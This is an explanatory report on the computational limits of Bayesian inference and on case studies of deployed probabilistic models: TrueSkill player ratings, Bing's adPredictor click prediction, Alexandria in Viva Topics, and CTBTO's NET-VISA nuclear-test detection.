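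One limit on inference no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. Suppose n people each pick one of n seats at random, with known probabilities, and the program observes that no two picked the same seat. The marginal likelihood is the permanent of the table of probabilities, and VP ≠ VNP implies that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute it for every table. Variable elimination only adds and multiplies, in an order that doesn't depend on the probabilities, so such methods can't be fast on all models. An algorithm whose steps depend on the probabilities might still be.

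The refuting algorithms are closely related to exact inference. They contract tensor networks, summing products of table entries over all values of the shared variables, as variable elimination does. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) restates OpenAI's theorem as a bound on this contraction, which takes time 2^O(σ/√(log σ)) for a network with about σ one-bit links, provided that no table has too many links.

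But nobody will use these algorithms for inference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and estimated that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would overtake the best existing algorithms at about 2^420 clauses, or 10^126. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that better constants cannot close the gap. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search methods in today's practical 3-SAT solvers.

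### Too many dimensions to guess

When exact inference is out of reach, the simplest approximation is importance sampling. The computer draws many guesses from a distribution that is easy to sample, often the prior, and weights each by how well it explains the data. This fails when the guesses rarely land where the posterior is. Statisticians measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the posterior of

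log(posterior density / density of the guesses)

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL divergence) samples are necessary and sufficient, with the divergence measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Suppose the guesses are drawn from a bell curve, and the posterior is a bell curve of the same width centered one standard deviation away. The divergence is then 0.5 nats. If the same mismatch occurs independently in every dimension, the divergences add and the required sample sizes multiply. Ten dimensions require exp(5), or about 150 samples. A hundred require exp(50), or about 5 × 10^21, which would take a computer drawing a billion samples per second about 160,000 years.

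In this example, a thousand times as many processors make only about 14 more dimensions feasible, and a million times as many add 28. Past the threshold, the error can also fall slowly. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), the theorem's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

More accurate measurements can make inference harder. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses how the required sample size grows as measurement noise falls. If a sensor becomes ten times as accurate, the posterior becomes about ten times as narrow, and samples from the prior fall within it about a tenth as often in each dimension the sensor measures.

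Particle filters have the same problem. These programs track a changing system by keeping a few thousand guesses about its state, reweighting them after each batch of measurements and copying the heaviest. In the hundred-dimensional example above, the heaviest of 1,000 guesses would on average carry well over half the total weight after one update, leaving the filter tracking little more than a single guess. Snyder and colleagues analysed this collapse in 2008. A plain particle filter is useless for a weather model because the model has millions of variables.

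*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests reducing the divergence by tempering, which brings in the data gradually through a series of intermediate distributions. In the hundred-dimensional example, the two bell curves are ten standard deviations apart. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so moving in ten steps of one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5 nats per step, compared with 50 nats for a single step. But the samples have to spread out again after every step, which usually requires MCMC.

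Training a neural network avoids this obstacle, even though the network can have billions of adjustable weights, because the computer calculates how to change the weights instead of guessing. With about as much computation as a few runs of the network, it calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts all the weights at once. Training also needs to find only one good setting of the weights, while a posterior requires the relative probabilities of all the settings that fit. Amortised inference uses this efficient training to approximate posteriors, but it requires a large number of simulations in advance.

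### How far a random walk gets

MCMC starts each guess from its current position rather than guessing blindly. In its basic form, the computer proposes a small random step. If the new point has a higher posterior density, the computer moves there. Otherwise, it either moves there, with probability equal to the new density divided by the current density, or stays where it is.

If a posterior is made of d independent bell curves, each with standard deviation 1, and each proposal changes every coordinate by a random amount of typical size s, the logarithm of the density ratio averages −s²d/2. With d = 100 and s = 1, the sampler accepts fewer than one proposal in 100,000. To keep a reasonable acceptance rate, s has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. A random walk takes about d steps of that size to cross the distribution, and each step requires a calculation for all d coordinates, so the total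 computation grows in proportion to d².

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the default method in Stan, uses the gradient. It treats the current point as a ball on a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior density, pushes the ball in a random direction, and follows its path in short steps of size ε. The ball travels a long way without doubling back as a random walk does. Approximating the path in steps causes an energy error of around ε² in each coordinate. These errors partly cancel, so their total is about ε²√d, and ε only has to shrink like d^(−1/4). The number of operations needed to cross the distribution then grows like d^(5/4). For 10,000 dimensions, leaving constants aside, that is 10^5, against 10^8 for the random walk.

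These growth rates apply to the easiest case. If the posterior is long and thin, both methods need small steps to stay inside it, and therefore many steps to travel its length.

Posteriors with separate peaks are even harder to sample. If two equal peaks are ten standard deviations apart, the density halfway between them is about 130,000 times lower than at the peaks. A random walk will almost never go there, and fewer than one push in 100,000 gives a rolling ball enough energy to get across. A run that found only one peak can look normal because nothing in its output indicates that the other exists. Network training also usually ends in one of many good solutions, but one is often enough for making predictions.

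Discrete variables make sampling harder because a yes-or-no choice has no gradient. The sampler must either flip such variables separately, which works poorly when several must change together, or have them removed by algebra before it starts. For decades, programmers had to do this algebra and write the resulting code by hand for one widely used class of algorithms. *From high-level inference algorithms to efficient code* describes a compiler that does both and roughly matches the speed of hand-written programs. A newer system, HyBit, instead converts continuous quantities into binary digits, so that b yes-or-no variables can represent 2^b values, and then applies exact discrete inference. For many common distributions, this conversion loses no more accuracy than ordinary rounding to the same number of values. The amount of computation then depends on how interconnected the discrete model's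 variables are, as measured by treewidth.

Engineers can usually design a neural network without discrete choices inside it. They use smooth quantities instead, such as the attention weights in Listen, Attend and Spell, so that the gradient reaches every part of the network.

Large data sets slow sampling because the standard acceptance rule compares densities that depend on every observation. A Hamiltonian sampler that ran 1,000 trajectories of 16 steps each would have to read a collection like Google's 15 million voice searches about 16,000 times. Network training estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step, so it makes useful progress long before it has read all the data once. Samplers can also use batches, but without a correction, the noise distorts the distribution they should reproduce. Variational inference works better with batches because it is an optimisation,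 like training.

Graphics processors can now run thousands of MCMC chains in parallel, which produces more samples per second once the chains have reached the bulk of the posterior. Running more chains doesn't shorten the time each one takes to get there, because each step in a chain depends on the one before.

### Growing certainty about the wrong answer

Even perfect inference cannot correct a wrong model, and more data can make its errors worse. In the earlier example of a machine with two alarms, the model's author forgot that a power glitch could set off both, but knew that faults occur in 1% of checks. Suppose instead that the program has to learn this rate from a log that records which alarms rang but not whether there was a fault.

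The program can attribute the extra double alarms only to extra faults. Its posterior for the fault rate centres on about 3.4% after both 10,000 and a million checks, while the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.02 percentage points, so the true rate of 1% becomes less and less probable under the posterior. When both alarms ring, the program now puts the probability of a fault at 0.92. The correct figure is 0.27, and the program with the known fault rate gave 0.77.

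When no setting of a model's parameters is right, the posterior usually settles on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. If one setting's divergence is lower than another's by just 0.001 nats per observation, then after 10,000 observations the odds in its favour are typically around exp(10), or 22,000 to 1. The posterior cannot show that all the settings are poor, because it only compares them with one another.

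The mistake is also harder to find than before. With the fault rate fixed at 1%, the log would have shown almost three times as many double alarms as the faulty program predicted. With a learned rate, the program predicts about 301 double alarms in 10,000 checks, and the log would show about 304. The program also predicts 979 single alarms where the log would show around 939, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The electrician could still spot the missing power supply by reading the code, but the log would no longer give anyone a reason to look.

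Training a neural network usually minimises the same kind of divergence, so networks can have the same problem in principle. But training selects from a far larger family of functions, so it is much more likely that one of them is close to the truth. The data must also contain the information needed to find the answer. Inspection records of actual faults do, but no network, however flexible, could recover the true fault rate from the alarm log alone.

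### The cost of writing models

All of this assumes that somebody has written the model. Kiselyov, Rompf and colleagues observed in *Meta-Programming for Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) that a serious application took expertise in the subject, in inference and in efficient use of modern hardware. Probabilistic languages aim to handle inference and hardware for users, but users must still supply knowledge of the subject. That knowledge is specific to each application, so little in a model of earthquakes helps in modeling insurance claims.

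End-to-end learning also requires human work, as Brooks argued, but more of that work carries over from one task to the next. To handle a new language or accent, a speech network mainly needs more recordings. Collecting and labelling examples can cost more than writing a model, but a company can hire many people to do it at once, while a good model of an unfamiliar subject usually takes a few experts a long time to build. Language models that write probabilistic programs may now be reducing the work those experts have to do.

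Checking that the answers are right also takes work. Kiselyov and colleagues pointed out that well-known systems, including Stan, could return plainly wrong results on some problems. An engineer can test a speech network by comparing its transcripts with what people said, but a posterior is harder to check because it usually describes quantities that nobody has measured. When a posterior looks odd, the user has to work out whether the model is wrong, the inference engine has failed, or the answer is correct.

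## Commercial products built on Bayesian inference, 2005 to 2025

Microsoft built three explicit models into products that very large numbers of people used. TrueSkill rates video game players, adPredictor estimated how likely people were to click on an ad, and Alexandria collected facts from company documents. All three relied on message passing, an approximate inference method that is much faster than MCMC when each calculation involves only a few linked quantities. TrueSkill is still in use. Bing had moved to a different click predictor by 2017, and Microsoft retired the product that used Alexandria in 2025.

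### How TrueSkill updates a rating

An online game has to match players of roughly equal skill, including people who have hardly played. Chess federations use the Elo system, which gives each player one number that rises after a win and falls after a loss. Elo handles only two players at a time, and its ratings are provisional for about the first 20 games. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, extended Elo to teams and to matches with more than two sides. It also replaced the single number with a bell curve, as an earlier chess system called Glicko had done. The curve's mean is the best estimate of a player's skill, and its standard deviation measures how uncertain that estimate is.

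On Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, a new player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33. In the generic language of the alarm example, a match that player A wins against player B looks like this, if draws are impossible:

```
skill_A = sample(Normal(25, 8.33))
skill_B = sample(Normal(25, 8.33))
play_A = sample(Normal(skill_A, 4.17))
play_B = sample(Normal(skill_B, 4.17))
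observe(play_A > play_B)
```

The third and fourth lines allow for good and bad days. In a team game, the model adds up the performances of each team's members and compares the totals.

Herbrich and colleagues represent the model as a factor graph, which has a node for each unknown quantity and a node, called a factor, for each line of the program. Each factor is linked to the quantities in its line. The computer works along the links, calculating a "message" at each one that summarises what one part of the graph implies about a quantity in another part. It starts from the skills, works down to the performances, takes account of the result and works back up to correct the skill estimates.

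The graph has no loops, so a single pass would give the exact answer if every message were a bell curve. But A's win rules out every case in which B played better, which cuts off part of a curve. The computer replaces the cut curve with a complete bell curve that has the same mean and variance, a method called expectation propagation.

For two players the whole calculation reduces to a few formulas. Let μ be a player's mean, σ the standard deviation and β the 4.17 points of day-to-day variation. If A wins:

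c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²

t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t)

new μ_A = μ_A + v σ_A² / c

new μ_B = μ_B − v σ_B² / c

new σ² = σ² × (1 − v(v + t) σ² / c²), for each player

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t. For two new players, c is 13.2, t is 0 and v is 0.80. The winner's mean rises by 0.80 × 69.4 / 13.2 = 4.2 points to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations shrink from 8.33 to about 7.2.

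If A had instead beaten a veteran with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1, A would have risen to 30.4 and the veteran would have lost less than a tenth of a point. The result tells us more about a newcomer's skill when the opponent's is well established, but it adds almost nothing to what we know about the veteran. Elo doesn't distinguish newcomers from veterans unless someone adds a special rule for beginners.

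The approximation that makes TrueSkill fast also loses some accuracy. After the match between two new players, TrueSkill's ratings give the winner a 76% chance in a rematch, but the exact answer under the model is 80%. A's win is mainly evidence about the difference between the two players' skills, which two separate bell curves cannot represent. Keeping the correlations between players would eventually require a joint distribution over everyone connected by a chain of matches. TrueSkill discards them and uses each player's latest curve as the prior for the next match, so it never took more than twice as long as Elo in tests by Herbrich and colleagues.

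Because they derived the update rules for this one model, TrueSkill, like the seismic monitoring model NET-VISA, is only weak evidence for general-purpose languages.

### How well TrueSkill works

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with a rival system on thousands of matches from the trial version of Halo 2, a shooting game. They measured how often each system predicted the wrong order of finish. In a second test, they took the 20% of matches that each system rated closest and used the other system to predict the results. If a system is good at finding even matches, its rival should have a high error rate on them.

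| Type of match | Elo, all matches | TrueSkill, all matches | Elo on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill on Elo's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players, each alone | 32.1% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| Four against four | 34.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| One against one | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| Eight against eight | 39.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% | 29.9% |

TrueSkill was barely better than Elo at predicting match results in general, and slightly worse for teams of four. It was much better at finding close matches, which was what Microsoft needed it for. Elo was a fairly weak baseline for team games, since the researchers had to extend it by averaging over pairs of players, but TrueSkill also did better in one-against-one play, which Elo was designed for.

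Herbrich and colleagues also tested whether the matches each system rated as most even ended in draws. TrueSkill failed this test for teams of four. They suggest this was because most of those matches were Capture the Flag, where a team's performance may not be the sum of its members' performances.

Beta testers exposed another false assumption, that a player's skill is fixed. Winn reports in *Allowing the skills to vary* that some testers' ratings got stuck at low values even as the testers improved, because after many matches a player's curve had become too narrow for new results to move it much. Winn reproduces the fault with an artificial player whose skill rises in steps, then fixes it by letting every player's skill drift slightly between matches. In Xbox Live's version, this adds 0.083² to the variance before each match. The change is as small as the line added for the power glitch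 in the alarm program, but here too it took evidence from outside the model to reveal the problem.

TrueSkill's largest limitation was that it used only the finishing order, so after a match between two teams of eight it had to update sixteen ratings from one result. Microsoft estimates that the system needs at least 12 matches per player to identify skill in one-against-one play, 46 with teams of four and 91 with teams of eight, and that the actual numbers can be three times as high.

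*TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes a new version of TrueSkill that also uses players' kills, experience, squad membership, tendency to quit and skill in other modes of the same game. The new version correctly predicted 68% of past match outcomes in Halo 5, against 52% for the original. Matchmaking aims for matches that are hard to predict, which helps explain why the original did little better than a coin toss. Much of the improvement presumably came from the extra data. The developers still had to specify how each kind of data depends on skill, but they could keep the rest of the model.

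### A readable model that players found confusing

Halo Infinite used TrueSkill 2 to calculate a hidden rating for each player and choose opponents. Players saw a separate rank. The game's developer, 343 Industries, explained in Halo Waypoint's *Closer Look* that someone who plays well on a losing team may deserve a higher hidden rating, but that raising a visible rank after a defeat would make no sense to players. The visible rank therefore never rose after a loss or fell after a win, although it moved towards the hidden rating over time.

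After a match, Halo Infinite players could see that the game had put them with people of quite different ranks. Halo Waypoint's *Matchmaking Ranked Improvements Winter Update* acknowledged the confusion and announced that ranked games would match people mainly by visible rank, while still using the TrueSkill 2 rating in the background. PiunikaWeb's *Halo Infinite ranked matchmaking is now CSR based* (2023) reported that the change had gone live. 343 gave up some of the benefit of its best skill estimate to use a number that players could follow. Engineers can inspect the assumptions in TrueSkill 2 one at a time, but this is of little use to players who want to know why a match was unfair.

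The change did not require a new skill model. Winn notes that TrueSkill separates estimating skill from deciding who should play whom, so a studio can revise its matchmaking rules without changing the skill model. Microsoft also built a separate matchmaking system. According to Microsoft's *TrueMatch Matchmaking System*, this system adjusts how uneven a match it will accept as the number of waiting players changes, and it halved waiting times in regions with few players.

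*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) says that TrueSkill's calculations are harder for people to interpret than Elo's, and that nobody has proved that players can't gain by manipulating TrueSkill. It suggests that this may be why the programming contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder wrote their own formulas. Herbrich and colleagues had already seen Xbox players protect their ratings by avoiding certain opponents, cheating or no longer playing.

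TrueSkill has been in use since it launched with the Xbox 360 in November 2005, and Winn reports its use in hundreds of Xbox games. Microsoft lists Halo Infinite and Forza Motorsport among the games that use TrueSkill 2. In 2025, Riot Games' *TL;DW* announced tests of a system called True Skill 2 in unranked matches of League of Legends. Riot said the system placed players correctly within 5 to 10 games, three to five times faster than the existing one, but wanted much more testing before using it in ranked play. Riot Games' */dev*, which sets out the changes to ranked play for 2026, does not mention the system.

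### adPredictor and the price of a click

When someone searches on Bing, advertisers compete in an auction for space beside the results. They pay only if the user clicks, so Bing ranks each advertisement by its bid multiplied by its estimated probability of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 with a 3% chance of a click, and another bids $1 with a 5% chance. Their scores are 0.06 and 0.05, so the first gets the top position. It pays just enough per click to match the second score, which is 0.05 / 0.03, or $1.67. Bing can expect to earn 5 cents each time it shows the advertisement.

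If Bing wrongly put the first advertiser's chance at 2%, the score would fall to 0.04. The second advertiser would win and pay 0.04 / 0.05, or 80 cents a click, and Bing could expect 4 cents. An error of one percentage point would cost Bing a fifth of its expected income from that position.

*Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes adPredictor, which won internal contests that Bing's managers held to find a better predictor of ad clicks. It had replaced the previous system by summer 2009 and later handled all of Bing's search advertising. The contests are better evidence of its quality than the published comparison, which was with naive Bayes, a very simple method.

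The model resembles a TrueSkill team game. Every fact about an impression (one showing of an advertisement), such as the search words, the advertiser or the time of day, has a weight. The program adds up the relevant weights, and a larger total means a more probable click. It stores each weight as a bell curve, so one click changes the weight of a rare search phrase a lot and that of a common one very little. Some facts, such as the user's identity, could take a billion values, but each has only one value per impression, so a prediction needs only a few weights. This mattered because Bing had to serve tens of millions of impressions an hour, each within a tenth of a second.

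A click predictor decides which advertisements people see, and therefore which data it learns from next. If it underestimates how often people will click a new advertisement, they may see that advertisement too rarely for the predictor to correct the mistake. The bell curves also helped with this problem, since wide curves show where another trial would be most informative. Quiñonero Candela's workshop slides from 2010 list a natural way to explore among adPredictor's strengths.

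By 2017 Bing Ads used a different design in production, described in *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* (Ling, Deng and colleagues, 2017). Several logistic regressions, which are weighted sums without the bell curves, passed their scores to a small neural network. Adding decision trees that corrected the network's errors improved AUC, a measure of how well a system ranks clicks above non-clicks, by nearly 0.9%. Ling and colleagues put the value of even a 0.1% gain in accuracy at hundreds of millions of dollars. With so much at stake, a company would need a very good reason to keep a model that was easier to read but slightly less accurate.

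Engineers still chose the network's inputs, such as the number of clicks an advertisement had received in the past six months, so this was not a victory for end-to-end deep learning. Deeper networks did better on stored data but gave small and unstable gains with real users. Ling and colleagues also kept an explicit assumption in the network that an advertisement's position on the page and its quality influence clicks separately, which worked better than letting the network combine them freely.

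Facebook's experience suggests why Bing could do without the Bayesian part. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, Sodhani summarises experiments in which adPredictor's method and ordinary logistic regression performed about equally well, though the Bayesian method stores two numbers for each weight and logistic regression stores one. Quiñonero Candela's own slides had called the input features "the secret sauce", and using decision trees to construct better ones improved Facebook's main measure of prediction error by 3.4%.

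### Alexandria's account of how documents arise

Alexandria comes closest of the three to the usual idea of a probabilistic program, because its researchers wrote the model and left the inference to Infer.NET. Microsoft used Alexandria in Viva Topics, a product launched in 2021 that built an encyclopedia of a company's projects, people and events from the company's files.

The program describes how a fact becomes a sentence. A project has a name, an owner and a completion date. A writer picks a template, such as "Project {name} will be released on {date}", and fills in the blanks, writing the date in one of several formats. Infer.NET reads a document by running this process backwards. It infers from "Project Alpha will be released on 9/12/2021" that the name is Alpha and that the date is either 12 September or 9 December, depending on whether the writer put the day or the month first. Alexandria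 keeps both possibilities, and drops the December date if another document gives the date as "September 12".

The same program decides whether two documents concern the same project by comparing the probability that one project produced both descriptions with the probability that two separate projects did. If unrelated projects are equally likely to finish on any day of the year, agreement on the exact finish date multiplies the odds of a single project by about 365. A misspelled owner's name counts against a match, but other evidence can outweigh it.

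Alexandria needed no labelled examples, because the program already contained knowledge about names and dates. This is useful when the documents are private and differ from one company to the next. But people can express the same fact in many ways. Alexandria learned thousands of templates from text, and Microsoft said that a neural language model could find facts the templates missed but would need more computation. Microsoft's account gives no figure for how often the extracted facts were correct.

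Microsoft's *Viva Topics has been retired as of February 22, 2025* attributes the product's retirement to a "generational shift in AI technology" and directs customers to Copilot, the company's assistant based on large language models. Pages that users had published remained as ordinary web pages, while those the software had generated on its own disappeared. Copilot can search a company's pages to answer questions, so it does not need a database of facts prepared in advance.

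No published head-to-head test explains the decision to retire Viva Topics, and commercial motives may have been enough. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Viva Topics Retirement Propelled by More Lucrative Copilot Opportunity* reports little sign that customers had taken to the product, which could give them thousands of topics to check and edit. Copilot cost $30 per user per month, while the article puts the price of Viva Topics at about $4, a figure it got from Copilot itself. The retirement shows that Viva Topics failed commercially, but not how well its probabilistic program worked, because Alexandria was only one of several technologies in the product.

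### Why TrueSkill lasted

TrueSkill solves one narrow problem, and each ratings update involves only the players in the current match and takes a few lines of arithmetic. It therefore avoided most of the difficulties of general-purpose inference. These advantages can't fully explain why TrueSkill has lasted, because adPredictor shared them and Bing still replaced it.

Bing could learn from billions of impressions, and small gains in accuracy were worth a great deal of money. A game's rating system has to estimate a newcomer's skill after only a handful of matches. Assumptions about luck and teamwork can then make up for missing data, as a pronunciation dictionary once did in speech recognition. A neural network trained on millions of other players' records might learn the same regularities. Microsoft compared TrueSkill with Elo and TrueSkill 2 with TrueSkill, so those results don't show whether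 a neural network would have done better.

Alexandria had to answer a much broader question than TrueSkill, since a company's documents can mention almost anything. A world model for checking an AI system's actions would be closer in breadth to Alexandria than to TrueSkill, unless its designers restricted it to a small set of possible actions and consequences.

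## Detecting nuclear tests from seismic signals, 2009 to 2025

NET-VISA, an explicit generative model that helps monitor the nuclear test ban, has a much fuller public record than the commercial products above. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna ran it beside an established program for years and published the results. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321. Most record ground vibrations, some detect sound in the sea or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material.

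### From vibrations to a list of events

Software at the data centre monitors each station's signal and records a "detection" when the recent average rises far enough above the long-term average. It notes the time, the strength, the direction the wave came from and how steeply it arrived. A second program then has to work out which detections at different stations came from the same earthquake or explosion. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports many thousands of detections a day, up to 90% of them false. Analysts review the resulting list of events, delete false ones, correct the others and add any that the program missed.

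From 2001 a program called Global Association grouped detections by searching a grid covering the Earth for sets consistent with a single event. Engineers had to tune many of its settings by hand. According to Arora and colleagues, the program missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half the events it reported were spurious. It also located events using only the stations that had detected something, although a nearby station's failure to detect an event helps locate it.

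CTBTO held a workshop in March 2009 to find out whether machine learning could do better, and NET-VISA came out of it.

### The model

In the generic language of the alarm example, the model looks roughly like this:

```
n = sample(Poisson(4.6 * hours))
for i in 1..n:
    event = sample(place, depth, time, magnitude)
    for each station and wave type:
        if sample(Bernoulli(p_detect(event, station, wave))):
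            add detection at time + travel_time + error
add false detections and coda detections
observe(the recorded detections)
```

The first line gives an average of 4.6 events an hour. The model draws each event's location from a smoothed map of past earthquakes with probability 0.999 and from anywhere on Earth with probability 0.001. Events become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. An event sends out 14 types of wave, and a standard seismological table gives the travel time of each. The chance that a station detects a wave depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. Arora and colleagues fitted these chances separately for each station, but also used data from the other stations when a station had few records.

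Coda detections occur when station software wrongly records as new arrivals the later peaks of a wave that has already arrived. They make up as many as half of all detections. A model that didn't account for them would infer spurious events to explain them.

NET-VISA scores a possible event by comparing two explanations of the same data, either that the event caused certain detections or that it never happened and those detections were false or coda. The score is the logarithm of the first explanation's probability divided by the second's, so a score above zero favours the event.

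Only three stations detected one small earthquake north of New Zealand. Without any detections, NET-VISA would have scored it −20.2, because any particular event is improbable beforehand and each station that doesn't detect it lowers the score. The three detections added 8.8, 12.6 and 14.8, for a total of 16.0. The older program's nearest event was 8 degrees from the analysts' location and used a different third detection. NET-VISA would have rejected that event, which scores −1.8 under its model.

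### A search built by hand

NET-VISA searches for the set of events with the highest total score, using four kinds of move. The birth move treats each detection as the first wave from an event at the surface and calculates the event's location and time from the wave's direction and steepness. It tries locations up to 5 degrees away and keeps the best. The improve-arrival move reassigns each detection to the event and wave type that explain it best, or to none. The improve-event move tries 100 random changes to an event's location, depth, time and magnitude. The death move deletes events that score below zero.

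NET-VISA's inference is specialized for seismology. Its birth move works only because a wave's steepness reveals how far it has travelled, and no general-purpose engine would have that fact built in. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) calls the search "heuristic". The search returns one best explanation instead of a posterior, so it can't report that an event was probably in one place but possibly in another. In the New Zealand example, the posterior had several peaks, and NET-VISA returned one about 2 degrees from the analysts' location. Arora and colleagues still preferred the search to simple MCMC methods because it was faster and more accurate.

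Arora's thesis, *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, classifies NET-VISA as an "open-universe" model, meaning that the number of objects is unknown. The search therefore needs birth and death moves.

The search also relies on the model's assumption that events are independent, which lets it score each event separately. This assumption is false after a large earthquake. Near the centre of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, aftershocks were five times as frequent as seismic events normally are worldwide. Arora and colleagues proposed updating the expected rate of events after each interval, which would leave the search largely intact, whereas having each event directly raise the chance of the next would require substantial changes to it.

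Computing time was a problem at first. One week of ordinary data took about four and a half days to process on a single processor core, and processing the Tohoku aftershocks in nearly real time required a machine with 160 cores.

### Results from 2009 to 2019

The main comparisons used the events that analysts had confirmed as the reference:

| Data | Found by the older program | Found by NET-VISA | Reduction in misses |
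|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 (researchers' test) | 69.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
| Three months from June 2012 (data centre's test) | 75.0% | 86.3% | 45% |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake (data centre's test) | 69.3% | 80.0% | 35% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 (operations) | 69.75% | 86.36% | 55% |

The first row is the source of the often-quoted figure of 60% fewer missed events. Arora and colleagues measured it on 832 events from a week held out of the training data. The gain was largest for weak events, which leave the least evidence. NET-VISA found 88.9% of the events of magnitude 2 to 3 and the older program found 50.0%, but there were only 36 such events. Above magnitude 4, the figures were 92.1% and 86.6%. NET-VISA was slightly worse at finding events more than 400 kilometres deep. It found 17 of 31, while the older program found 20, perhaps because NET-VISA's prior treats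 all depths as equally likely.

The data centre's own tests showed smaller gains than the researchers' test. The centre's tests used a different matching rule and a stricter list of events, each detected by at least three primary stations. In the 2012 test, 340 of the 7,898 reviewed events also had too few automatic detections for any grouping program to find them. Excluding those events raises NET-VISA's reduction in misses from 45% to 55%.

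The analysts' list is an imperfect reference because the analysts had started from the older program's output, which made them more likely to confirm what it had found. Arora and colleagues also checked NET-VISA and the analysts' bulletin against regional networks, which have many more stations. Of 132 events in the continental United States, NET-VISA found 19 and the bulletin contained four. Staff at the data centre later ran NET-VISA offline on all the data from 2013. It found more of the reviewed events than the older program did, and a smaller share of its detections were unconfirmed. It also found more independently located events than the analysts had.

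Two analysts then reviewed 116 extra events that NET-VISA proposed for three days of data that had already been analyzed. They accepted 42 as real, but only six of those met the official criteria for the final bulletin.

### What the fall in misses means

In operations from July 2018 to July 2019, the older program missed 30.25% of the reviewed events and NET-VISA missed 13.64%, a reduction of 16.6 percentage points, or 55%. When the operators reported these results in 2020, they forecast only a ten percent decrease in the missed-event rate. They did not say whether they meant ten percentage points or a tenth of the misses, but the measured reduction was larger in either case.

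A modest forecast makes sense if it refers to events the whole centre misses, because analysts were already recovering many events by hand or with a scanning tool. The final bulletins improved much less than the automatic list did. In the 1,200 days after all analysts began using NET-VISA, they recorded 4.6% more events than in the previous 1,200 days, about seven more a day.

The operational comparison is also biased in NET-VISA's favour, because by 2018 analysts were seeing its suggestions, and some events entered the reference list because NET-VISA had proposed them. But it had found almost exactly the same share, 86.3%, in 2012, when analysts were not yet using it routinely.

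False events remained common. About 52.54% of NET-VISA's events matched nothing in the final bulletin, compared with 55.90% for the older program, although some of the unmatched events were real but too weak to qualify. NET-VISA also listed about 16% more events, so an analyst checking every entry would have had about 9% more to discard.

### Could the earthquake map hide a nuclear test?

NET-VISA's location prior favours places where earthquakes have happened before, so reviewers worried during the evaluation that it might penalise a nuclear test at a quiet site. The model's structure made it possible to measure this effect. North Korea's 2013 test had an overall score of 821.5, to which the location prior contributed −12.7. The most favourable location that year would have contributed −4.4, so the quiet site lowered the score by about 8 points. The least favourable location, at −23.8, would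 have lowered it by only another 11.

A large explosion, however, is easy to detect because so many stations record it. The earthquake north of New Zealand, which scored 16.0, is a better guide to a weak one. It happened where the earthquake map was favourable, and the older program's location for it had a log prior 7.3 points lower. Evidence of the same quality at a place that quiet would still score 8.7, and the event would be kept. An event that scored less than 7.3 in the busy location would fall below zero in the quiet one and be dropped. The map can therefore cause NET-VISA to miss a test, but only one it could barely detect anyway. The 2013 version also limits the penalty by spreading a 0.001 share of the probability evenly over the Earth, so no place can score more than 6.9 points (the natural logarithm of 1,000) below what a flat map would give it.

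### Sixteen years from workshop to approval

NET-VISA began producing a list alongside the older program's in July 2017. From January 2018, all analysts used it as a supplement, reviewing the older program's list first and then pressing a button to see what else NET-VISA had found. Reaching this stage took almost nine years from the workshop. During that time, the developers extended the model to underwater and airborne sound and built an interface for analysts. The centre was also cautious because the older program had detected every North Korean test since 2006.

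Replacing that program took longer still. In June 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still presenting tests of the full processing chain in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) reports that NET-VISA outperformed the older program but created some events that did not meet the official definition of an event. Enforcing the definition reduced NET-VISA's advantage.

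Experts also worried that because NET-VISA relearned its statistics every week, one failed training run could disrupt the service. Shashkin and colleagues made it more predictable by replacing the weekly statistics with ones from about ten years of data. In a test covering 13 May to 8 July, NET-VISA found 78.0% of the analysts' events with the new statistics, up from 77.0% with the weekly ones. An error measure in which a missed event counts about ten times as much as a false one fell from 0.233 to 0.228.

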